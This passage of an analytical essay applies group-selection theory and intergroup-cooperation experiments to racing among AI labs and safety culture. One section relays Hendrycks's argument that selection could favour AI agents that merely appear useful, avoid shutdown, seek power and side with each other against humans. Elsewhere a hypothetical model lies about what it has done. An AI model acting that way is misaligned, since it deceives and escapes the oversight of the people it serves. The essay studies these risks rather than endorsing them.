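Repeated dealings made cooperation within a group possible, and competition between groups kept it from collapsing, even though only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies was between groups. Together, the two mechanisms produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. The resulting strategies were generous towards group members and stingy towards outsiders.

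The same project tested this prediction with Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, who played a one-off version of the game. First movers sent more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second movers tended to respond to transfers from their own group with larger transfers, and to transfers from outsiders with smaller ones. These results fit the prediction and support the combined explanation, but they come from one setting, and other histories might have produced the same behaviour.

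The condition about movement between groups may be the most relevant one for AI companies. In the models, people who change groups after cooperating but before the groups compete take the gains with them. An engineer who leaves for a rival likewise takes skills that colleagues helped build, so frequent moves between companies should weaken any selection for loyalty. Employees of one company also work together repeatedly while their company competes with others, the combination that worked best in the models. Both points are inferences from models of small ancestral groups.

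### Donations and lost letters in Belfast

If conflict reliably triggered parochial altruism, people who felt threatened by another group would help their own group more and the other group less. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested this in Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants have a long history of violence. They surveyed 940 people in 22 neighbourhoods and paid each £5. They then invited 466 of them to donate some or all of the money to one recipient, chosen at random for each person: a Catholic primary school, a Protestant primary school or the charity Save the Children.

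About 76 percent of participants gave to a school of their own religious group, and 52 percent gave to a school of the other group. People who felt least threatened had an estimated 64 percent chance of giving to the other group's school, compared with 20 percent for those who felt most threatened. Feeling threatened had no clear relationship with giving to one's own side. The researchers also dropped stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented Catholic and Protestant charities and a neutral one. A letter addressed to the other side's charity had an estimated 70 percent chance of being posted in the least threatened neighbourhoods and 30 percent in the most threatened. There was no evidence that threat increased help for one's own side. Income predicted overall generosity better than threat did.

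Those comparisons cannot establish what caused the difference, but riots in Belfast allowed the researchers to track changes over time. The riots began after the city's council voted in December 2012 to fly the Union flag on fewer days. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, repeated the donation experiment in two neighbourhoods during the riots and again afterwards. Average donations fell by about £1.03 during the riots, after adjusting for differences such as income and age. Donations to people's own schools fell by about £1.23 and recovered afterwards.

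The estimates are rough because the project divided its 228 donation experiments among three kinds of recipient, and only 49 of them took place before the riots. The fall in donations to people's own schools was not significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the data show no sign of the rise that the theory predicts.

Silva and Mace suggest that cohesion may bring a group no advantage in disputes over schools, housing and flags. Giving to a primary school would also do little to help either side win a riot. The findings therefore count against the broad claim that conflict makes people more generous to their own group, but not against the narrower claim that people make sacrifices that help their group compete. They also fit Weisel and Zultan's experimental distinction between group and personal threat, because a riot outside someone's home threatens both the person and the group.

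An AI race may therefore make employees less willing to help other companies without making them any more loyal to their own. Even then, it would be harmful if companies shared fewer safety methods with each other.

### Whether companies and states meet the conditions

The table applies the conditions for selection, which Hendrycks credits to the biologist Richard Lewontin, to loyalty within groups. It adds the number of groups, which matters in Cooney and colleagues' formula. The entries are based on judgement rather than measurement.

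| Condition | Frontier labs | States | The world as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ in loyalty | Probably, though staff move between them | Yes | No, there is only one group |
| Differences persist | Partly, through founders, hiring and routines | Yes, through institutions and schooling | Nothing to compare |
| Enough groups | Doubtful | Yes overall, but few lead in AI | No |
| Successful groups replace others or others copy them | Sometimes | Rarely through conquest, more often through copying | Impossible |

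When staff move between companies at random, the companies become more alike. But when people join or leave because of their beliefs, as in Jacob Coxon's resignation, each company becomes more uniform internally and more different from the others, and selection between groups acts on these differences.

Copying can spread a successful company's habits much faster than bankruptcy could, but it also removes the differences between companies that selection depends on. And a company may copy only the product. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. After users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome, which didn't require Microsoft's staff to become more like Google's.

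With so few labs, luck can also look like selection. If the most close-knit lab made a lucky discovery and grew, and the others copied its working hours, the between-group term in the Price equation would be positive even though loyalty contributed nothing. A convincing test would need to measure loyalty beforehand and show that it caused the success. This would be easier in an industry with thousands of small firms.

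Selection between groups cannot operate at the global level, because there is only one world. If humanity fails to cooperate and suffers a catastrophe, no better-organised world will replace ours and pass on its habits. Selection among states could still favour an institution that benefits the world, but only if it also helps the states that adopt it. Restraint that benefits the world but puts the restrained state at a disadvantage would have to come from deliberate choice.

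### Companies that employ AI agents

Harré's framework, built on the Price equation, treats people and AI agents as separate populations. It divides change within a company into selection among its people, selection among its AI agents, and the interaction between them. For example, an AI agent's good work could lead the company to expand the human team that uses it.

The framework separates a group's performance, or how well it does its job, from its fitness, or how far its practices spread through budgets, hiring or imitation. A safety team might do excellent work and still shrink because its budget depends on sales, in which case selection would work against its practices.

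Harré's worked example shows how a company's rules can change whether it is better to cooperate or defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each serve one year in prison if both cooperate and two if both defect, while a lone defector goes free and the other player serves three. The institution lengthens a defector's sentence in proportion to their past defections, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. If each past defection adds 0.4 years, a player who has defected three times serves 1.2 extra years for defecting again. Defecting shortens the original sentence by only one year, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does.

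In the framework, companies with different rules compete, and a set of rules spreads if its benefits minus its costs exceed the average. The benefits depend on how well a company's own people and AI agents perform and work together, not directly on what rival companies do, and the framework has no term for harm to outsiders. It can therefore explain why effective internal discipline spreads, but it cannot show whether that discipline makes an industry's race worse.

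One of the case studies Harré uses to support the theory is an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts. Absenteeism, safety incidents and protests followed, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. Harré interprets this as selection against badly designed rules, but Amazon may simply have been correcting a mistake. Evidence of selection between companies would have to show that companies with such systems did worse than companies without them.

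Maine's lobster fisheries come closer to parochial altruism. Local groups of fishers, known as harbour gangs, defend informal territories by warning intruders, interfering with their traps and destroying their gear. Harré argues that the gangs that cooperate and conserve best catch more in the long run. Their hostility to outsiders may benefit the lobster stock by limiting how many people can fish. Hostility between groups racing to build a dangerous technology has no such benefit.

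The equation also counts only changes in how much influence each person or AI agent has, and omits changes in the people and agents themselves, as when a company retrains a model or an employee learns a new habit. Frank's version would include these changes in its second term. They are likely to be large for AI systems, which Harré notes can adapt much faster than people or institutions. Harré leaves open how to measure the interaction terms with real company data, so for now the framework organises questions about AI in companies but has not produced any tested predictions.

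### Selection on AI agents themselves

The AI agents in Hendrycks's argument meet the conditions for selection more easily than companies do. Agents can differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and users adopt some agents more than others. Agents can also go through many generations in the time a company takes to change its culture.

Selection can occur under these conditions, but they don't determine which traits it favours. Hendrycks lists being useful to users, appearing useful, avoiding shutdown and seeking power among the traits that might help an agent spread. The balance among these traits depends on how well customers, developers and regulators can tell real usefulness from apparent usefulness, and the argument that selection favours selfish agents is strongest where they cannot.

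Hendrycks argues that group selection produces "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", and compares AI agents to chimpanzees that help their own troop and attack others. He is replying to the objection that selection between groups can favour altruism, so it might make AI agents kind to people. On his account, once people no longer add anything to a group of AI agents, groups without people would outcompete mixed ones, and the agents would side with each other against humans.

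Frank's formula supports the first half of this reply. If a company runs thousands of identical copies of one model, all the inherited variation lies between groups, so r in the formula is 1 and competitiveness within the group falls to zero. Copies of one model could therefore evolve to cooperate more completely than people in any company do. The result would weaken if the copies learned separately and began to differ, because selection could then favour the selfish ones.

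The second half of the reply depends on where the boundary between groups falls. Frank points out that the mathematics works for any grouping, so it doesn't determine whether an AI agent's group is "all AI agents" or "everyone and everything at this company". At present, companies that combine people and AI agents compete with each other, and each tends to keep the agents that help it win. This selection would favour agents that are loyal to their company, including its people, and hostile to rival companies' agents. Hendrycks's prediction becomes more plausible if groups of AI agents start to survive and spread without human staff. On this reading, the nearer danger is that AI agents strengthen the rivalry between the companies that own them.

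*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) offers some direct evidence about AI agents in groups. Language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a tournament that compared repeated play, competition between groups, and both together. Combining them raised overall cooperation, mainly because agents cooperated more within their own groups. The size and consistency of the effect varied between models and depended on how well a model understood the tournament.

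The pattern resembles those in the evolutionary models and Papua New Guinea, but the cause may be different. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of teams and rivals, so they may reproduce human habits without having gone through selection themselves. An experiment on selection would have to remove losing groups, copy winning ones with small changes, and track whether the agents become more loyal to their own group and more hostile to others over many rounds. It would also need a version in which helping one's own group harms the others.

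## When cohesion makes agreement between groups easier

In most of the models and experiments so far, groups use their cohesion to compete harder. Cohesion can also help a group keep a promise to a rival. If a lab's chief executive agrees to stop training larger models for six months, rivals have little reason to rely on that promise unless the lab's researchers, board and investors go along with it.

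### Promises that leaders cannot keep

Putnam contrasts involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot get a promise ratified at home, with voluntary defection, in which a leader could keep the promise but decides not to. American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Japan's Prime Minister Sato could not keep a promise to President Nixon about textiles.

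Fear of involuntary defection can block a deal even between people who trust each other's intentions. From 1985 to 1987, the West Germans doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the US budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Putnam calls this doubt a key obstacle to economic coordination.

The governments at the Bonn summit of 1978 also seem to have worried more about whether their partners could keep their promises than about whether they would cheat. Their agreement had no safeguards against cheating, such as making each side's steps conditional on the others'. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices, by which point a purely selfish partner would have been tempted to back out. But the negotiators had worked hard on what Carter could get accepted at home, and he told reporters that each leader had been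 "careful not to promise more than he can deliver".

The two kinds of defection need different remedies. A threat of retaliation can deter a leader who is tempted to cheat, but it does little when a leader's supporters refuse to follow. Such a leader needs to promise less or win more support first. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart because, as Putnam notes, a leader who cheats can pretend to have been overruled. When a lab's chief executive says that the best researchers would leave if the lab slowed down, rivals cannot easily check the claim. The same problem applies to the slowdown pledges of September 2026.

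Cohesion reduces involuntary defection only if members support the agreement or will obey a leader who does. A workforce united by the goal of being first is cohesive, but its leaders can deliver on fewer agreements.

### Sixty rounds with and without talk

Goren and Bornstein tested the effect of cohesion when the same two groups meet repeatedly. They divided 120 students at the Hebrew University into 20 sessions, each with two teams of three that played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma for 60 rounds. In ten sessions, nobody could talk. In the other ten, teammates talked privately for six minutes before the first round, two minutes before each of the next nine, and one minute before each round after that. Opposing teams never talked. After each round, everyone saw how many members of each team had contributed, and nobody knew how many rounds were left.

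Contributions averaged 63 percent when teammates talked and 25 percent when they didn't. Each player earned 5 points per round under complete peace and 3 under full conflict, so talk lowered average earnings. But few of the sessions with talk were close to the average.

| Outcome with talk | Sessions | Contribution rate after a round in which no opponent contributed | Share of possible gains earned in the last 30 rounds |
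|---|---|---|---|
| No contribution | 4 | 4% | 85–100% |
| In between | 3 | 82% | 26–32% |
| Near-full contribution | 3 | 87% | 0–11% |

The last column runs from 0 percent, if everyone contributed in every round, to 100 percent, if nobody did.

Cohesion widened the range of outcomes because it let a team carry out either of two sensible plans. A team could have everyone contribute regardless of what the opponents did, which guaranteed at least a tie. Or it could have nobody contribute as long as the opponents did the same, which paid more if they reciprocated. Each plan is an equilibrium between the teams when the game repeats. Silent teams had trouble carrying out either plan, and their contributions slowly declined.

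The four peaceful sessions depended on the threat of harsh retaliation. If even one opponent contributed, the contribution rate rose to 86 percent in the next round. The 86 percent figure is better evidence of reciprocity than the 4 percent in the table, because Goren and Bornstein sorted the sessions by outcome, and peaceful sessions have few contributions after a peaceful round almost by definition.

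Teams made peace by cutting their contributors from three to zero in a single round, and they often stayed at zero for at least one more. Smaller cuts worked badly. In one session, a team cut to one contributor and its opponents matched it for a while, but then one team raised its contributions, the other followed, and the game ended in full conflict. Goren and Bornstein suggest that opponents can mistake a small cut for a teammate slacking off. A team does best by attacking if it thinks its opponents are losing cohesion, but it has a reason to make peace if it thinks they can still retaliate. Goren and Bornstein therefore call cohesion a necessary condition for effective cooperation between groups.

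Four peaceful sessions are few for such a strong conclusion, but what teammates said to each other supports it. Nobody in those sessions voiced distrust of a teammate. In every peaceful session with complete recordings, both teams explicitly discussed the idea that everyone would do best if nobody contributed, but this happened in only one of the other six sessions. Competitive remarks about the opponents were about as common in peaceful sessions as in hostile ones, so the teams apparently did not need to like each other to stay peaceful.

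Whether this gamble is worth taking in AI development depends on how the risk changes with the labs' effort. If the risk rises steadily with total effort, loosely organised labs whose effort gradually declines may be safer on average than cohesive labs that could end up at either extreme. If one racing lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, a partial slowdown offers little protection, and the complete peace of those four sessions becomes much more valuable.

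### How cohesion makes retaliation credible

The earlier example with two teams of three shows why a team's ability to retaliate matters. A team that attacks an idle opponent gains 1 point per member. If k opponents fight back in every later round, each attacker earns 1 − 2k points in each of those rounds, compared with 0 if both teams had kept the peace. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, attacking brings no net gain when δ is at least 1/(2k).

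| Opponents who would fight back | Chance of another round needed to deter an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 17% |

A fully cohesive team can therefore keep the peace even when the game will probably end soon, while a team whose members would all free ride cannot deter anyone.

The calculation assumes that the victims notice the attack at once. If they can all fight back but the attack stays hidden for n rounds, the attackers collect their extra point n times, and peace requires δⁿ to be at least 1/6. This means the game must have at least a one-in-six chance of still going when the victims discover the attack. If the attack stays hidden for ten rounds, each round must have at least an 84 percent chance of being followed by another.

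### Helping one's own side without harming the other

In the standard intergroup prisoner's dilemma, members can help their own group only by harming the other group. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) changed this by giving each member money to keep or to put into either of two pools. Both pools helped the member's own group equally, but only one harmed the other group. Almost all contributions went to the harmless pool. When members could talk within their group, they contributed more to that pool but did not increase the harm to the other group. Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) had groups play the game repeatedly, and members again mostly chose to help their own group without harming the other.

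With a harmless option, a member can still give up 5 points to give themselves and each teammate 2 points, but the opponents lose nothing. Each contribution creates 1 point overall instead of destroying 5. If all six players contribute, each gains 1 point, whereas full contribution to the harmful version costs each player 5. Cohesion helps everyone here because free riding is the only obstacle to that gain.

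These experiments suggest that much of the apparent aggression in the standard game comes from people who want to help their own group and have no way to do so without harming the other. But choosing the harmless pool takes little restraint in these experiments, because both pools help a member's own group equally. The harmful pool adds only the satisfaction of getting further ahead. AI companies face a harder choice, because winning a rival's customers usually earns more than work that doesn't harm the rival. Harmless work may have to become more profitable before companies choose it as readily as students do.

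In the Good Behavior Game, a classroom programme described in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013), pupils agree on rules of good behaviour and then split into teams that compete to follow them. Every team that stays below a set number of misbehaviours gets a small reward, such as a pick from a prize bowl, so one team's success takes nothing from another. In a randomised trial in Baltimore, children who had played the game in their first two years of school were less likely to have been suspended by sixth grade. The trial tested the whole programme, so it cannot show how much the use of teams contributed. A government or a large customer could copy the design by rewarding every lab that meets a safety standard, instead of only the first one to launch.

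### Talks between groups and shared goals

Goren and Bornstein's teams had to signal through their choices. In Bornstein and Gilula's experiment, talks between opposing teams brought peace in the assurance game but not in chicken. In the earlier experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, which allowed discussion only within each team, most teams competed in both games. These were separate experiments, but comparing them suggests that meeting the opponents brought peace in the assurance game. Cohesion probably helped too, because each member decided alone after the meeting, and one teammate who went against the agreement would have ruined it.

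Every member of both teams took part in those meetings, but negotiations between companies or countries usually involve only a few leaders. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif warns that a leader who gets too far out of step with the group in such talks will lose its support, a problem close to Putnam's involuntary defection.

Sherif studied boys aged eleven and twelve at camps. His team formed two groups and had them compete in a tournament with prizes. The boys began calling each other names, fighting and raiding cabins, while solidarity within each group increased. The researchers then brought the groups together for meals and films, but this contact did not reduce the hostility, and the boys used it to insult each other.

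Relations improved only after the researchers introduced what Sherif calls superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. A water shortage affected the whole camp, neither group could get a popular film by itself, and the vehicle needed to fetch food broke down when everyone was hungry. After a series of these problems, the share of friendship choices that went to the other group rose from almost none to 23 percent in one group and reached 36 percent in the other. The harshest judgements of the opponents fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

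The same boys went through each stage in order, so the passage of time may explain part of the change. Sherif also bases his conclusions on the 1949 and 1954 camps and leaves out a third, held in 1953. The results are therefore a good reason to take shared goals seriously, but a poor guide to how large their effect would be among adults with money at stake.

Avoiding an AI catastrophe looks like a superordinate goal, since no lab can prevent one alone if the others keep racing, but it only encourages cooperation if the labs' leaders see it that way. Leaders who think the safest outcome is for their own company to build advanced AI first believe they can prevent a catastrophe without the other labs, so fear of one gives them a reason to race. The danger is also harder to see than an empty water tank, and people in the industry disagree about its size.

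In his 1949 study, Sherif also found that a common enemy can unite two groups. He avoided this method in the 1954 study because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. If American labs cooperated with each other to beat China, they would intensify the competition between the two countries.

### Ostrom's nested institutions

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Each user gains by taking more, but everyone loses if they all do. In her early research, Ostrom followed water users in southern California who eventually agreed to limit pumping before seawater could ruin the groundwater.

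From many such cases, Ostrom derived eight design principles for groups that manage a resource well. Wilson and colleagues list them as:

1. clear boundaries
2. benefits in proportion to contributions
3. a say for members in making the rules
4. monitoring
5. sanctions that start small and grow
6. quick and fair ways to settle disputes
7. the right to organise
8. coordination among groups that belong to a larger system

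According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, such arrangements are usually missing where groups have failed. This is a correlation across case studies, which leave out some groups that failed too completely to be studied.

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that talk alone reduces overuse in laboratory versions of these problems. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, talk had the opposite effect on average, probably because the students could talk only with their own side, whereas Ostrom's users talked with the people whose overuse would harm them.

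Wilson and colleagues argue that members of a group that follows the principles have few ways to gain at each other's expense, so they can succeed only as a group. A company that follows them is also a stronger competitor. To restrain a race, the principles have to apply between companies as well, with each company treated as a member that the others can monitor and sanction.

Nesting could also help with involuntary defection. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes the general idea that each outer layer of an institution supplies what the layer inside it cannot. A lab can promise its rivals a pause, but it cannot stop its investors from replacing the chief executive who made the promise. A law that binds every lab would still apply after the chief executive was replaced.

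Ostrom's approach and the laboratory results differ most over retaliation. Goren and Bornstein's peaceful teams answered a single contribution with almost everything they had, whereas Ostrom's successful groups often responded first with gossip or a gentle reminder. All-out retaliation may have worked in the experiment because everyone saw exact numbers after every round. When information is poor, it can turn a misunderstanding into a war. Although it must still be backed by the threat of something worse, a mild first response gives the other side time to explain what happened and gives a leader who has suffered an involuntary defection time to regain control.

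Applications of the principles to AI have so far concentrated on problems other than rivalry between labs. Harré applies them to firms that deploy AI agents. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies them to shared resources such as pooled data and openly licensed models, and finds that graduated sanctions are the least developed element.

### Five conditions for restraint

Together, the experiments and Ostrom's cases suggest five conditions under which cohesive groups are more likely to hold back than to fight. The last column of the table is based on judgement rather than measurement.

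| Condition | In the experiments | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | 60 rounds with no announced end | Frequent releases, though a large enough lead might end the contest |
| Visible conduct | Exact contributions after every round | Products and papers are public, but most training runs are not |
| A harmless way to help one's own side | A pool that left the other group alone | Published safety research, which usually earns less than a launch |
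| Contact between groups | Whole teams met before deciding | Some leaders and employees talk, but most employees are not involved |
| A group norm aimed at safety | Both teams discussed holding back as the best outcome | Official statements are public, but what managers reward is not |

In the worked example, repeated interaction keeps the peace only if there is a reasonable chance that the game will still be going when cheating is discovered. This looks like the easiest condition to meet, since the same few labs compete month after month, but a lab that expects a secret training run to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation. Repeated interaction therefore deters cheating less when people expect advanced AI to be more decisive.

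Visible conduct is probably the weakest point. A lab can see when a rival releases a model, and perhaps when it builds a data centre, but not how the rival divides its computing power between safety research and training a larger model. It may not even recognise a rival's restraint. A rival could have read OpenAI's partial pause in frontier-model development as caution or as a sign of trouble. The pause resembled the small cuts in Goren and Bornstein's experiment, which opponents rarely reciprocated. A complete halt that outsiders could inspect would be a clearer signal, but it would require the lab to give up much more.

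Employees who move between labs may bring some of the missing information with them, which can make a lab's promises easier to check. But their moves also weaken cohesion, which can make it harder for the lab to keep those promises.

A lab can help its own side without harming rivals by publishing safety research, which is fairly easy to observe because anyone can read it. But rivals cannot see whether the lab also uses that research to go faster. Employees of rival labs have had some contact through jointly signing "Pacing the Frontier", but signing did not require them to bargain or to carry out an agreement. In laboratory experiments, contact worked when fear drove the conflict, so its value here depends on how much greed, rather than fear, drives the AI race.

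A safety norm is the hardest of the five to verify from outside. A lab can publish its principles, but its rivals would learn more from seeing whom it promotes, whether it has ever delayed a profitable launch, and what happens to an employee who asks for a delay.

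## Safety culture and loyalty inside AI companies

A safety norm can lead a cohesive company to act with restraint, but it can also help the company beat its rivals. Such norms are part of a company's safety culture, a term that spread after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. In 1991, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority and give each safety issue the attention it deserves.

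Loyalty is a readiness to make sacrifices for the company. It often goes together with a strong safety culture, since a loyal engineer may report a flaw to help the company do well. The two conflict when a safety problem threatens something the company wants. Suppose an engineer discovers, two days before a launch, that a model sometimes lies about what it has done. If the safety culture is strong, the engineer reports the problem and someone with the authority to delay the launch takes it seriously. If the company has only loyalty, the engineer may spend two nights looking for a fix, fail to find one, and then describe the problem as mildly as they truthfully can.

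A lot of safety work pays for itself because customers prefer models that follow instructions and keep their data private. A strong safety culture restrains a company only when it leads the company to give up something that a rival could take.

A reputation for caution can also attract skilled people. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. Its reputation therefore seems to have helped it hire someone whose job was to make its models more capable. This is only one hire, but the same could happen wherever skilled people care about safety and can choose their employer.

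### Unethical acts for the company's benefit

In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham (2011) use the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their organisation, its members, or both. One example, from BYU News, is lying to placate customers. Most research on misconduct at work instead concerns people who steal from their employer or sabotage their colleagues.

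Umphress and Bingham propose that such behaviour can come from identification, in which people see the organisation as part of who they are, or from wanting to repay a good relationship with their employer. Both can lead people to overlook the moral side of what they are doing, which Umphress and Bingham call neutralization.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, tested part of this idea in two field studies. They expected people who identified strongly with their organisation to be more willing to act unethically on its behalf, especially if they also believed in returning favours. The results supported the combined effect of identification and belief in returning favours, so loyalty seems most dangerous in people who feel they owe the company something. The studies were correlational, so they cannot show that loyalty caused the misconduct.

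Later research covers a wider range of motives. *Good intentions, bad behavior* (Mo, Lupoli and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on acts that people intend as help but that break laws, norms or standards of proper conduct. An employee might do this to help a single colleague or the company. Purdue University's *when helping crosses a line* lists typical forms, such as softening numbers, reporting selectively and "forgetting" to mention bad news. Employees often see such acts as good teamwork, which makes them hard for researchers and managers to spot.

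None of this research was on AI companies, but AI safety depends heavily on people passing on bad news, and small favours to the company can add up to a serious failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worrying test result must go through four people to reach the chief executive, and each has a 90 percent chance of passing it on intact. It would then arrive intact 66 percent of the time. If loyalty lowered each person's chance to 80 percent, that figure would fall to 41 percent, even if nobody told an outright lie.

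### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and had a stated duty to humanity. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

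The employees who signed the letter were cooperating at the company level. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The directors could believe this because the mission concerned people outside the company, but the staff saw that their colleagues' work was about to disappear. By acting together, the staff defeated a board that existed to put the collective interest above the company's.

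The case is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and reported in 2024 that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The staff therefore did not have to choose between speed and safety. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

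Microsoft's job offers made the staff's threat to leave credible. If they had left, much of the same work would have continued at Microsoft, so the board had little power to stop AI development. Staff equally united behind safety could have used the same threat to force a delay.

### Whether a cautious lab slows the race or speeds it up

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the more responsible of the two. The case for building advanced AI despite fearing it is that a cautious lab at the frontier raises standards for everyone, because it can study the most capable models, show that safe products sell, and give rivals and governments practices to copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology.

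Rivals sometimes copy each other's safety measures. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, without waiting for others to do the same. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, while the heads of several labs were endorsing a joint slowdown. Outside evaluators have less reason than employees to soften bad news, but those who share an office with the staff for years may come to feel like colleagues.

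Coxon thinks Anthropic's caution has made the race worse. In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not fully absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. If he is right, a strong safety culture combined with distrust of rivals makes a company a particularly determined competitor, because employees can see working late as a way to protect humanity.

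Coxon later made a more specific accusation, which 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) relays from Business Insider. He said that Anthropic largely started the recent race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He also said that Anthropic's push forced OpenAI to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as cost, but Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was better placed than most to judge.

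The two sides disagree little about the danger. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's response to the resignation: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said the risk from current models is low, but Anthropic does not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI more capable than people would obey its creators. Coxon and Amodei differ mainly over what rivals would do if Anthropic held back. Coxon is optimistic about agreements between American labs, and he criticises Anthropic's leaders for not believing that negotiation with governments is possible.

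### How likely the cautious lab must be to lead

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the cautious lab does not exist. If it exists and leads the field, its care lowers the risk to 5 percent. If it exists and others lead, the risk is 25 percent, because its entry has made them hurry. With a chance q of leading, the overall risk in percent is

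5q + 25(1 − q) = 25 − 20q

This is below 20 only if q is more than 0.25, so the lab makes the world safer only if it has more than a one-in-four chance of leading. This threshold depends heavily on the other inputs.

| Risk if the lab leads | Risk if others lead after its entry | Chance of leading it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 25% | 50% |
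| 15% | 30% | 67% |

In the first row, the lab does not make anyone hurry, so any chance of leading is enough for it to reduce the risk. If it also raised its rivals' standards, so that the risk when others lead fell to 18 percent, it would help even if it never led. The argument about standards and Coxon's reply are therefore both about whether, when others lead, the lab's presence pushes the risk above or below 20 percent.

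The lab's own conduct can also change these inputs. With a 30 percent chance of leading and the original figures, the overall risk is 19 percent, slightly lower than without the lab. Suppose the lab then hurries, which raises its chance of leading to 40 percent but adds 5 percentage points to the risk no matter who leads. The overall risk rises to 22 percent, which is higher than it would be without the lab.

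Several labs may make the same calculation. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. Suppose each of three labs believes that it has a one-in-three chance of leading and that it alone is careful. Each puts the overall risk at about 18 percent and concludes that it should stay in the race. If none is more careful than the others, the risk is 25 percent, and each would have done more good by staying out.

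Nobody has measured any of the four inputs. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement of total risk, and it does not show how that risk would differ under another leader or without Anthropic. The chance of leading is the easiest to guess, because outsiders can compare released models, but today's leader may not be the first to build a dangerous system. The effect of a lab's entry on its rivals' speed is especially hard to estimate, since nobody can observe the same industry without that lab.

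### An experiment on racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people respond when a rival takes a risk. It analysed data from 338 people recruited online, who each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

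Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner or joint winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between versions of the experiment.

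The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on. The earnings are calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

At the two higher risk levels, players would have done far better if both had chosen Safe, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. This is partly because a player who leads by half a step wins the whole prize. Even at the highest risk level, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

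Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. The higher rate of Unsafe choices in that version may therefore not be due to the lower risk alone.

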